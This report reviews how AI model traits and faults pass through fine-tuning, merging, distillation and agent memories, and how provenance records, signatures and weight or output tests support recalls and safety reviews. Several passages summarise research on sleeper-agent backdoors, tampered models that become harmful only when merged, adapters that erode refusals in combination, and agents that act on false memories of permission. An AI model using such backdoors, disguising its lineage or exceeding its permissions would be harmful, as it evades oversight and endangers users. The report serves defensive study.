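Laboratory fine-tunes may differ from the ones people publish. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared public relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with that model on 15 benchmarks. Eight models scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety. However, one of the eight was the untuned model from which Meta made the instruct version, so it is not a descendant. Without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points and the median about 2. One model lost 14 points and another gained 6. A group of Qwen fine-tunes showed no average loss in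 safety. Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented models and included some that their makers had deliberately made unsafe, so these figures do not describe a typical fine-tune.

They also tried to repair the models by calculating a small correction from the instruct model's weights and internal activity and adding it to each of its relatives without retraining. The average safety score of the eight Llama models rose by about 8.5 points, with little effect on general ability or on how often they refused harmless requests. The Qwen models also became safer, but with larger trade-offs. Related models evidently keep enough in common for one repair to work on many of them, and an ancestry record would show which models to repair.

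Faults can be more durable than safeguards. Gong and colleagues cite experiments with "sleeper agents", models in which researchers planted a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular cue), and note that such behaviour can survive later safety training. Because the researchers planted it on purpose, the result is more relevant to sabotage than to accidental faults. But it still means that developers can't assume safety training has removed every fault a model inherited from its parent.

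Most of these experiments cover one generation. Gong and colleagues leave open whether protections survive a long series of different updates. If each round of fine-tuning removed 5 per cent of the remaining refusals, a model five generations down would keep 77 per cent of the original refusals, but real losses may be less regular. *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes 7 per cent of downloads to models with two or more series of modifications, so long lineages are a small part of what people use.

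### Merging

A model merged from two parents does not necessarily get half its traits from each. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a small model, Gemma-3-1B-IT, one to grade the harmfulness of medical requests on a four-level scale and the other to refuse harmful requests. They then merged the two with equal weighting, using four common methods. The table shows two of these methods, simple averaging and DARE-TIES, which randomly drops many of the fine-tuning changes and tends to favour the larger ones where the parents conflict.

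| Model | Harm graded correctly | Attacks refused | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading parent | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusing parent | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Merge by averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Merge by DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The merged models refused nearly as many attacks as the refusing parent, but they graded less accurately than random guessing, which would be right about a quarter of the time. The two parents' changes to the weights were almost independent, so they did not simply cancel out. But the refusing parent had trained on about 262,000 examples, compared with 9,000 for the grading parent, and its weight changes were four to five times as large in every layer.

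Choudhary and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 9,000 examples for each parent. Under three of the four methods, the merged models still graded no more than 10.5 per cent of requests correctly. The model merged with the fourth method, DARE-TIES, graded 20 per cent correctly but refused only 29 per cent of attacks. Unequal training data therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The experiment covers one small model and one pair of skills, but it shows that a merged model can lose a safety skill even when both parents have had safety training.

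Merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise the safety of the result, according to a 2024 study by Hammoud and colleagues, cited by Choudhary and colleagues. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested a milder case by merging instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, each with its own untuned base model. As the base model's share grew, scores for avoiding toxic text fell to about the base model's level, while scores for hazardous knowledge hardly changed.

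The paper argues that such merges create no new risk because they are at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. This is a reasonable argument about attackers, who gain nothing from the merge, but it is less reassuring for a user who assumes that the merge has kept the tuned parent's safeguards.

Even ordinary merges can produce models that are too permissive or too cautious. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes some merged models that begin with a refusal and then give partial help with a harmful request. Others inherit the more cautious parent's refusals without fully keeping the other parent's competence, and so refuse harmless requests.

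Two parent models that each pass tests can also produce a dangerous merge, at least if someone has tampered with them. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered pairs of models so that merging them would have this effect. The altered Mistral models gave harmful answers to 23 and 26 per cent of harmful requests, much like the originals, but their merge did so for 85 per cent. Merges of the unaltered models gave harmful answers about as often as their parents, so these results do not suggest that merging is usually this dangerous.

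Someone who knew which models the altered ones came from could have noticed differences. The two altered Llama 2 models gave harmful answers to 26 and 29 per cent of requests, compared with 3 and 8 per cent for the originals. Every altered model also scored 5 to 16 points lower than its original on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge.

*Colluding LoRA* (2026) reports the same kind of failure with adapters. The base model's refusals held when each adapter was used alone, but many were lost when the adapters were combined. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also warns that combining harmless components can create unexpected vulnerabilities. A reviewer would therefore have to test the combination as well as its parts.

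### Distillation

A student model learns the behaviour shown in its teacher's outputs, which is the purpose of distillation. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also pick up traits that are not visible in those outputs, an effect they called subliminal learning.

Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with, for example, cats, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers and trained a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose cats more often than before, although this training included neither the instruction nor any text about cats. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They found that it depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model.

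*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes one hypothesis about how this works. Unrelated words may be entangled inside a model, so that making certain numbers more likely also makes the word "cat" more likely. A student that learned to imitate the teacher's numbers would then acquire the preference as a side effect. Different base models would probably have different entanglements, which would explain why the effect requires the teacher and student to share a base model.

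Nief and colleagues also found that the effect is fragile. They trained each student on 10,000 lists of numbers, using low-rank adapters of various ranks, or sizes (the adapter in the example near the start had rank 8). A preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, and both were weaker at much lower or higher ranks. The effect disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of an adapter. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

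The system prompt also mattered. Some students learned to prefer wolves under Qwen's default system prompt. In tests with the same prompt, about 50 per cent of their answers at the best rank mentioned wolves, against a baseline of 9 per cent. With no system prompt, only 13 per cent did.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behaviour. That makes it a poor tool for an attacker, but there is still reason to record distillation, because adapters are a common way to fine-tune models and a developer who tests a student under a different prompt could miss a trait that reappears in use. These tests used preferences for things like animals and trees, so they do not establish how easily a harmful tendency would spread this way. If a record named both the teacher and its base model, a reviewer could at least identify the students that share a base with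 their teacher.

### Memories and skills

A fault can also last in an agent's memories or skills, as the saved workaround showed. Gong and colleagues survey studies in which compromised information or experience kept affecting an agent after the interaction that introduced it. One benchmark, EAL-Bench, links false memories of permission to unauthorised actions. Suppose an agent records that its user allows it to delete old files, when the user approved only one deletion. It may delete files in later sessions even though nobody asked it to break a rule.

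This can happen without an attacker, because an agent that summarises a successful strategy may leave out the conditions that made it safe, such as working on a test server.

Bad advice could then pass to other agents in notes like those Anthropic's researchers gave to new instances of a small model. Gong and colleagues add that problematic conventions may spread between agents through interaction alone. An agent could then pick up a habit from an unrelated agent it had worked with, and a record of its model's ancestry would not show this.

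### Family resemblance among 1.86 million models

Experiments on single models cannot show what happens across a population of them. To study this, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg built family trees of models on Hugging Face. Each model there has metadata, a set of labels that includes its licence, task and languages. The labels can also name the model's parent, which is the model a developer made it from, and the researchers used them to link parents to children.

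One tree starts with a language model from IBM and has 147 members over five generations. The IBM model has 18 children, but only two of them have children of their own. A few other lineages are nearly 40 generations deep.

The trees' accuracy depends on the labels, so a link is missing if a developer did not declare a parent. Two sizes of the same company's model also count as unrelated if each is listed as its own base model, even if the company trained both in much the same way. Laufer and colleagues used only fine-tunes when comparing relatives, because merges would turn the tree into a more complicated network.

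Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance by comparing the terms in two models' metadata, giving more weight to rare terms. Closer relatives were generally more alike than distant ones, but siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random mutation should produce the opposite pattern, since each child would differ from its parent in its own way. The researchers conclude that fine-tunes tend to change in the same direction.

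Part of the resemblance may come from the tools developers use. About 30 per cent of derived models have a model card (the page that documents a model) whose wording indicates that it was generated automatically. A tool that fills in the same labels for all its users would make siblings look alike even if their behaviour differed.

Licences are one trait that can change down the tree. Laufer and colleagues examined about 320,000 links between parent and child models and found that the child had a different licence in 15 per cent of them. The changes tended to be from restrictive licences, such as those of Llama and Gemma, to permissive ones, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. The Gemma licence requires developers to pass its terms on to anyone who receives a derived model, so some of these changes may break the parent's licence.

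*Economies of Open Intelligence* finds an apparently opposite trend, in which licences that restrict acceptable uses account for a growing share of downloads. The two findings are compatible, because downloads of base models under restrictive licences could be growing even while the people who modify those models choose looser terms.

A child model's card is also about half as long as its parent's on average, a drop of roughly 5,000 characters. Shorter cards are not always worse, since a fine-tune may not need to repeat everything about its base model. But each modification adds something new to explain, and voluntary documentation tends to get shorter as modifications accumulate.

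### Where the genetic comparison helps and misleads

The comparison with genetics is most useful after someone finds a fault. If a base model has a backdoor, its descendants are the obvious models to check first. A list of those descendants could also show which models the same repair might fix, as in Han and Takahashi's experiment. A shared base model also matters for subliminal learning.

A breeder can often make a fair guess about the offspring of two well-known animals, but someone who knows both parents of a merged model still has to test it. An animal receives most genes intact from one parent or the other. Averaging two models produces weights that neither parent had, and an ability can depend on many weights together. This may be why Choudhary and colleagues' merges lost the ability to grade harm.

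One system may also have many parents of different kinds. An agent might use one company's base model, a second company's adapter and a third company's skill library, and the adapter's training data might include answers from a fourth company's model. Full siblings share about half their genes, but no single figure would express how closely this agent is related to another, because two agents could have the same base model and quite different skills, or the reverse. An investigator tracing a fault would need to know which part contained it before deciding which relatives to check.

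The most serious mistake would be to treat every shared fault as inherited. The Llama and Mistral models in Fraser and colleagues' experiment came from different companies and would be unconnected in a family tree of models, but both complied with more harmful requests after training on the same data.

An investigator could use a crossed experiment to tell inheritance from the effect of shared data. They would train copies of the suspected parent and of an unrelated model, some on the suspect data and others on clean data. If copies of both models develop the fault only after training on the suspect data, the data is the likely cause. If the suspected parent's copies have the fault after either kind of training and the unrelated model's copies have it after neither, the parent's copies probably inherited it. If the fault appears only when the suspected parent is trained on the suspect data,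 a developer could prevent it by changing either the parent or the data.

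## How can a model's ancestry be recorded, and tested when the record is missing?

An investigator must identify a suspected parent before running the crossed experiment. A provenance record names the parents if the developer filled it in honestly. Without a record, the investigator can compare the model's weights or outputs with those of possible parents. These comparisons do not depend on the developer's honesty, but they reveal much less than a good record would.

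### What a provenance record contains

The table divides the record that Müller and colleagues propose into seven fields.

| Field | What the developer enters | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | The exact version of every model, adapter or teacher used | Finding a faulty model's descendants |
| Operation | Fine-tune, merge, distillation or quantization, with its settings | Judging which traits are likely to have passed on |
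| Data | Every dataset and its version, including session logs and other models' outputs | Finding models that share a faulty dataset |
| Code | The version of the training or merging program, and the random seed | Repeating the operation |
| Operator | The person or organisation responsible, and any agent that did the work | Knowing whom to contact, and whether a system modified itself |
| Tests | Each test, the version tested and the result | Separating tested descendants from untested ones |
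| Approvals | Who allowed the change or release, and on what conditions | Checking that a person agreed to it |

A parent model's name does not reliably identify it, because a developer can upload a new file under an old name. The training-data field has to list the model that generated any synthetic text, or distillation will look like ordinary training.

The same fields can describe changes to an agent's memory or skills, but the entries would accumulate quickly. If an agent revises its notes 200 times a day and its operator records only one snapshot each night, an investigator could trace a bad note to the day it appeared but perhaps not to the task that produced it.

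### Hashes, signatures and logs

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same number, while changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A fine-tune's record can therefore identify its parent by hash, and anyone with a file can check whether it is that parent.

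Hashes can't show that two files are similar. A quantized copy may behave almost exactly like the original, but its hash is unrelated. Searching for a faulty model's hash will find exact copies and any records that list that model as a parent, but will miss altered copies whose makers recorded nothing.

A digital signature shows who vouches for a file. The developer generates two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. A program uses the private key and the file's hash to produce the signature. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file.

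A developer could still sign one record today and a different one next year, leaving out a parent that has turned out to be faulty, and both signatures would be valid. An append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, makes the substitution visible. In a simple design, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so altering entry 40 breaks its link with entry 41. The log's operator could hide this by recalculating every later entry, so outsiders need to keep their own copies of the latest hash. If a hash they saved no longer appears in the log, someone has rewritten the log. But a log can't reveal a parent that the developer never entered.

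### What a signed model proves

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, introduced a standard format for signing models in June 2025. A program hashes every file that belongs to the model, which may include weights, settings and datasets, then lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it. The program stores the signature separately, so signing does not alter the model (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).

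Developers can sign with a company certificate, a certificate they issued themselves, a bare key, or Sigstore, an open-source system that can tie a signature to an online identity. These options don't give equal assurance, because anyone can issue a certificate in a famous laboratory's name. Users who receive a self-issued certificate therefore need another way to confirm that the key belongs to the laboratory it names.

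A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since the key holder signed them. It does not show that the model is safe, since a developer can sign a model with a backdoor, or that the stated parents are the true ones. Maruseac and colleagues describe entries for training data and model versions as future additions to the format. Even with those additions, someone could sign a false statement about a model's parents, but the signature would make it hard for them to deny having made it.

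Some large publishers have adopted the format. NVIDIA signs every model in its NGC Catalog, according to its *Model Signature Verification*. OpenSSF reports a prototype at Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, that signs models automatically during upload. Automatic signing would spread the practice quickly, but it mainly proves which account uploaded a file. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, approved guidance on signing in September 2025. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sets the longer-term aim of making records about models tamper-proof, as well as the files.

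Signatures help only if users check them. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied 1,156 Python files from 817 public software projects. All the files referred to models that a security scanner had flagged, and none of the recurring patterns of code included a check on where the model came from. This shows that warnings and signatures can exist without reaching the people who load the models, although projects that do check may be missing from the sample because they avoided the flagged models.

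### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of an AI system's components, such as its models, datasets and licences. It extends the inventories that software companies already use to find which of their products contain a faulty component. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats for software inventories, now have fields for AI.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) tested how much of such an inventory a program could fill in from public information. The study generated inventories for the 97,940 models on Hugging Face with more than 100 downloads, about 3 per cent of the models there. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100.

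This score is generous because every inventory earned the full 20 points for required fields, which include the inventory's own serial number and format version and contain nothing about how the model was made. The average for documentation specific to AI, such as limitations and training settings, was under 20 per cent. Only 39 per cent of the inventories named any dataset, so a search for models trained on a faulty dataset would miss most of these models. About 73 per cent gave a licence.

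Erfan and colleagues generated the inventories themselves, so their study does not measure how many developers publish inventories. They also counted the fields that had entries without checking whether the entries were true. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif points out that CycloneDX and SPDX document a model's lineage without verifying it cryptographically.

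False entries are harder to make if the training system writes the record. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, which generates a signed inventory during training, with hashes and details of the datasets and computing environment. Another system, AICert, uses secure hardware to tie a model to its training settings and data. With either, a developer trying to hide a parent model would have to interfere with the system or train the model somewhere else. A reviewer could refuse models without such a record, but many honest developers would also lack one.

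### Recalling a faulty fine-tune

Suppose a company publishes a base model. One developer fine-tunes it to answer legal questions, and another trains an adapter that improves its Spanish. A third developer merges the fine-tune with the adapter. A fourth asks the merged model 100,000 questions and trains a small student model on the answers, starting from another company's base model.

A tester then finds that the fine-tune invents court rulings. The person running the recall searches for every record that lists the fine-tune's hash as a parent, and finds the merge. The same search with the merge's hash finds the student, and with the student's hash it finds nothing. The recall therefore covers three models.

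| Model | Parents in the full record | Recalled with the full record | Recalled without the distillation entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | No | No |
| Fine-tune | Base model | Yes | Yes |
| Adapter | Base model | No | No |
| Merge | Fine-tune and adapter | Yes | Yes |
| Student | Merge, by distillation; another company's base model | Yes | No |

The base model still needs testing, because the fine-tune may have inherited the fault from it. If it did, the recall should cover every descendant of the base model, including the adapter. The merge and the student may be sound, because merging and distillation do not pass on every trait. A sensible recall would suspend and test them, then restore any that pass.

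If the distillation entry is missing, the student's record lists only the other company's base model, so the search stops at the merge. The student stays in use, along with anything made from it.

The missing entry could also mislead a later investigation. If users report that the student invents rulings, an investigator will see the same fault in two apparently unrelated lineages. The investigator might conclude that the fault arose twice, or blame the other company's base model and recall descendants that don't have the fault. A separate record for the 100,000 answers, naming the model that wrote them, would have connected the student to that model even if the student's developer had listed only the dataset.

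Nguyen and colleagues ran a search of this kind, starting from 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a scanner had flagged for security problems, such as files that could run hidden code. Only 136 of these models had any declared fine-tunes. They had 419 in total, 43 of which the scanner had also flagged.

The other 376 were not necessarily safe. One popular flagged model had 24 fine-tunes. The scanner had not examined most of them, and only four had moved to a safer file format. The same flagged model appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 public applications, so a recall that covered only the model and its descendants would have left many users exposed. The count of 419 is also probably too low, because it relies on the same voluntary labels as Laufer and colleagues' family trees.

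### Comparing weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether two models were trained from the same random starting weights. The test needs both models' weights, but no training data or records.

The test relies on the order of the hidden units in each layer of a network. A layer contains thousands of these units, each with its own set of weights, and their order is arbitrary. The random starting weights influence what each unit learns to do, and fine-tuning usually leaves this arrangement in place. If one model is a fine-tune of the other, unit 1 in one should therefore resemble unit 1 in the other, and so on through the layer. There is no reason to expect this match between models with separate random starts.

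A program pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the pairs that give the best overall match. It then measures how well the pairing preserves the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1)).

Here h is the number of units in the layer, and dᵢ is the difference between the position of unit i and that of its partner. If every unit pairs with the one in the same position, r is 1. If the pairing is random, r is close to 0, usually within 0.02 in a layer of 10,000 units. The program converts r into a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would line up at least this well by chance, and combines the p-values from all the layers.

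Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 public models that share Llama-7B's design. It identified all 69 related pairs. In their published examples, the p-values for related pairs were too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. Since the pairs come from only 21 models, the test could still occasionally miss related pairs among other models.

The false-positive rate can be derived mathematically, provided that training treated all the hidden units alike. At a threshold of 0.001, the test would wrongly link about one unrelated pair in 1,000. An investigator could set a far stricter threshold and still identify the related pairs in this experiment.

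Shared training data does not seem to cause false positives in the test. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on one dataset from different random starts and compared them at four stages, using four versions of the test. Only one of the 16 p-values fell below 0.05, which is about what chance would produce.

The basic test requires two models of the same design, and someone hiding a model's origin can defeat it by altering the weights in ways that leave the outputs unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a more robust version, which compares two sets of signals inside each layer. It can compare models of different designs and show which parts they share. For example, it identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta used to build the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. It still recognised a fine-tune of Llama 2 after the researchers replaced and retrained any one of its 32 main processing blocks.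 This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed much as true p-values would be.

### Comparing outputs

Investigators often can't get a suspect model's weights, especially if a company offers the model only as an online service. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that requires only sending prompts to the models and reading their replies.

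The tester sends the same short, random prompts to the suspect model and a candidate parent, then computes μ, the share of prompts on which both produce the same next token. The tester avoids prompts with obvious continuations, because nearly any model would complete a famous quotation the same way. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the tester measures the suspect's agreement with control models that are not its ancestors. The test reports a parent only if the suspect agrees with the candidate significantly more often than with every control.

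Suppose the suspect model gives the same answer as the possible parent on 41 per cent of prompts and as the closest control on 38 per cent. With 1,000 prompts, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time, too often to meet the usual 5 per cent threshold. With 3,000 prompts, the probability falls below 1 per cent. More prompts let the test detect fainter resemblances, but some of those come from similar training data rather than descent.

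Results on more than 600 Hugging Face models show a trade-off between precision, the share of reported parents that are correct, and recall, the share of derived models whose parent the test finds.

| Prompts per model | Precision, models of 1–4 billion weights | Recall, models of 1–4 billion weights | Precision, models under 1 billion | Recall, models under 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
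| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Even with 3,000 prompts, recall only reached 89 per cent for the larger models and 82 per cent for the smaller ones. More prompts would add little, because the true parent was the closest match for only 93 per cent of the larger models and 89 per cent of the smaller ones.

The choice of controls can matter even more than the number of prompts. With four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55 per cent for the larger models and below 10 per cent for the smaller ones, which included specialised medical and coding models. Two medical models may agree with each other far more than with general-purpose controls, even if neither descends from the other. Precision was close to 100 per cent when the investigators tested one named parent instead of searching for the best match. The test is therefore better suited to checking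 a parent the developer has declared than to finding one the developer left out.

Later methods have different requirements. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact tests based on the order in which the original model saw its training data. The original developer must be willing to use or disclose at least part of that order, and the tests are fairly resource-intensive. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that returns a set of likely relatives and aims to include all the true ones with a chosen level of confidence, which could suit models with several parents. *Stemma* (2026) requires the source model's numerical scores for possible next tokens but only text from the suspect model. It assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade the test.

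### Heavy retraining, merging and distillation

Comparing weights still works after a lot of further training. Zhu and colleagues correctly linked Llama 2 to Llemma, a descendant trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on. Comparing outputs is probably less reliable after retraining, because fine-tuning is meant to change what a model produces. Nikolić and colleagues warn that extensive changes can hide a model's parent, but they give no figure for how much accuracy falls as retraining increases.

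There is less evidence about merges. The robust weight test found parts of Mistral-7B in StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a model of a different design that includes some of Mistral's layers. Averaging the parents' weights is a different operation. But if the parents share a base model, their hidden units should still be in much the same order, so a weight comparison would probably detect the shared ancestry. Neither paper's main results include separate error rates for averaged merges.

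The weight test cannot detect distillation whenever the student is trained from its own random starting weights. Zhu and colleagues define such a student as independent because it inherits no weights. In the recall example, the test would link the student to the other company's base model but not to the merged model it was distilled from.

Comparing outputs might work better, since a student learns to imitate its teacher's answers. But two models may also give similar answers because they trained on similar data, and Nikolić and colleagues do not report how well their test recognises distilled students. Existing tests are therefore least able to replace the entry that went missing in the example. They also can't recover the history of an agent's notes or skills, which leave no trace in the model's weights.

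### Could a test support enforcement?

Comparing two models' weights could support an enforcement decision that depends only on whether the models share an origin. For example, Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2-70B. A result that clear would be strong evidence against a developer's claim to have trained a model from scratch.

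A recall usually depends on whether a model descends from the faulty version, not just whether the two are related. Zhu and colleagues' test cannot distinguish a parent from a sibling or a more distant relative. If the base model in the recall example had ten other fine-tunes, all ten would test as related to the faulty fine-tune, although none descends from it. Publication dates could rule out some possibilities, and testing each model for the fault would show which ones need attention. But the weight comparison alone would not justify withdrawing any of the ten.

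An output comparison is weaker evidence, particularly when a regulator screens many models. Suppose a test finds 85 per cent of derived models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. If 500 of 1,000 models descend from a faulty model, the test will flag 425 correctly and 25 wrongly. If only 20 do, it will flag 17 correctly and 49 wrongly, so about three-quarters of the models it flags will not be derived from the faulty one. The precision that Nikolić and colleagues measured could fall in the same way if derived models were rarer than in their collection.

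Wrongly identifying a model as a descendant and missing a real descendant can both cause harm. Nikolić and colleagues note that a finding of descent might lead a company to take legal action, or to withdraw a model and retrain it from a clean parent, while a missed descendant leaves a model with the original problem in use. They did not test their method against a developer who deliberately disguises a model, which is the case a regulator would most need to handle.

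A regulator could reasonably rely on an output comparison to ask the developer for a provenance record and access to the weights. If the weights then show a shared origin that the signed record omits, the regulator would have good evidence that the record is false, whether or not the model has inherited the fault.

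## What would a safety review of a modification involve?

A reviewer can learn from a complete provenance record what went into a modified model, but not whether the model is safe to use. To judge that, the reviewer would first read a description of the change and decide how thorough the review should be. The reviewer would then test the resulting model and compare it with each of its parents. Someone other than the proposer would approve or reject the change, and the developer would release an approved version to a small group of users first. The developer would also need a way to withdraw that version and anything made from it. Some systems that rewrite their own harnesses already follow several of these steps, though mainly to protect performance rather than safety.

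### Describing the change and setting the depth

*HarnessX* (2026) describes a system in which a language model repeatedly edits an agent's harness. Each proposed edit comes with a change manifest, which lists the components the edit alters, its expected effect on the agent's behaviour, and the tasks on which the agent should do better or worse. An edit that adds code must also come with a quick test showing that the code runs.

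The predictions make a manifest more useful than a plain list of edits. If the proposer predicts a change only in how an agent formats dates, but the agent then refuses fewer harmful requests, the reviewer knows the proposer misunderstood the edit. For a safety review, the manifest should also list any safeguards the change could affect.

In HarnessX, a component called the Critic compares the manifest with records of the agent's earlier runs and can request one revision. An ordinary program then applies fixed checks. The manifest must be complete, any new code must run, and the agent must still solve the tasks it solved before. The Critic's assessment doesn't affect these checks, so a persuasive but mistaken argument can't get an edit accepted. The program archives failed edits with the reason for rejection. However, it can detect a regression only on tasks the system has already recorded.

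HarnessX also has an optional mode for edits that improve some tasks and harm others. It can keep such an edit as a separate variant and test it only on the tasks sent to that variant. This would be a poor way to test safety, because a harmful request might reach any variant. Each one needs the full set of safety tests.

The description also determines how much review a change needs. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of tests that runs automatically after certain changes, such as a new model version, a new prompt template or a major update to the documents the system searches. The tests cover important tasks and past failures, and check for problems such as weaker refusals. Running such tests is a sensible minimum for every change.

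Whether a change gets a deeper review could depend partly on how hard it would be to undo. According to *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026), developers can reverse an update to a model's separate output layer without touching the rest of the model, but must restore the whole saved model to reverse an update to its embedded layers. The taxonomy calls merges "lineage-opaque" because nobody can attribute a merged model's behaviour to a single parent.

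Gong and colleagues describe self-improving systems by how long changes last, what the system may modify, and how much of the process runs without outside intervention. A reviewer would also want to know how many users and later versions a change could reach. The table shows one way to set the level of review based on a change's scope, persistence and spread.

| Change | Scope | Persistence | Spread | Review |
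|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction for one internal agent | One piece of text | Until someone edits it again | One team | Automatic tests |
| New skill in a shared library | Text or code | Passes to new agents | Every agent that uses the library | Automatic tests, and a person reads the skill |
| Adapter for a customer-service model | Added weights | Until the company unloads it | One company's customers | Tests with the base model and harness, independent approval, staged release |
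| Merge for public release | All the weights | Permanent once people download it | Anyone | Full tests, comparison with every parent, independent approval |
| Change to the review's own tests | Decisions about later changes | Affects every later version | All descendants | Independent approval by a person, and a new check of past decisions |

Before any testing, thresholds like those of Rana and Singh could rule out some changes, such as one that lets an agent acquire its own cloud computing.

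### Testing the combination

Reviewing adapters one at a time leaves their combinations untested. A library of 100 reviewed adapters contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. If a full test takes an hour on one machine, testing the pairs would take nearly seven months and testing the sets of three more than 18 years. Adding one more adapter creates another 100 pairs and 4,950 sets of three. Users can also load adapters at different strengths, so a single pair can produce many different models.

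Models that pass tests separately can be dangerous when merged, as the experiments with tampered models showed. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that the safety assumptions behind each adapter's evaluation may no longer hold once adapters are combined. It adds that a harmless-looking adapter may gain wider authority inside a working agent. For example, an adapter that makes a chatbot too willing to agree with users may be only a nuisance, but the same tendency could cost a company money in an agent that can issue refunds. A review should therefore test the model with the harness and permissions it will have in use.

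Reviewers don't need to test every possible combination, because people use very few of them. An approval could cover one exact combination, identified by the hashes of the base model, adapters and harness, together with their settings. A different combination would need a new review. Testing adapters individually would still save time by eliminating the bad ones early.

Retraining creates a similar problem. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that a test of one saved version does not describe the next, even if the developer uses the same training recipe. A company that retrains its model every week should therefore test each new version.

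### Comparing a model with its parents

A reviewer also needs to know what safety properties a model has lost through modification. *Safety Direction Adapter* notes that organisations may reuse public fine-tunes without repeating the original safety work, so a loss could go unnoticed unless someone compares the fine-tune with its parent model.

For merges, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *DarwinX*, use a strict rule. Their system evolves a population of agent harnesses without changing the underlying model, and combines harnesses that are good at different tasks. It keeps the combined harness only if

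S(child) ⊇ S(v₁) ∪ S(v₂) ∪ … ∪ S(vₙ),

where S(v) is the set of tasks that harness v solves. The child must therefore solve every task that any of its n parents solved. A safety reviewer could ask the same of a merged model, with correct handling of safety tests in place of solved tasks. The merges that kept one parent's refusals but lost the other's ability to grade harm would have failed.

The rule for ordinary edits is looser. An edit's gains must outweigh its losses, and the total loss must stay within a set tolerance. Small losses can still add up if reviewers compare each version only with the one before it. An agent that changes every day and loses 0.5 per cent of its remaining correct refusals each time would have only about 16 per cent of them left after a year. DarwinX partly guards against this by re-testing promising variants on tasks that their lineage is known to solve. A safety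 reviewer could also compare each new version with the last one that received a full review.

### What a clean test can establish

If a model fails with probability p on each use, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate still plausible at 95 per cent confidence, which is about 3/n when n is large. After 3,000 trials without a failure, this upper limit is about 0.1 per cent.

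An upper limit of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate is weak assurance for a widely used system. If people used the model two million times a day, that rate would mean 2,000 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the tester would need about three million trials without a failure. A single failure in the original 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16 per cent.

Small differences between a model and its parent are even harder to detect. If the parent fails in 0.1 per cent of trials and the child in 0.2 per cent, a reviewer would need about 23,500 trials of each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

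These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 3,000 trials were 300 questions, each worded in ten ways, and the model always responded the same way to all ten versions of a question, they would provide no more evidence than 300 trials, and the upper limit would be about 1 per cent.

Repeated attempts weaken the evidence further. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If an automated system proposes 20 such models, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent. The reviewer therefore needs to know how many candidates failed before one passed, and should run the final test on questions that the proposer has never used.

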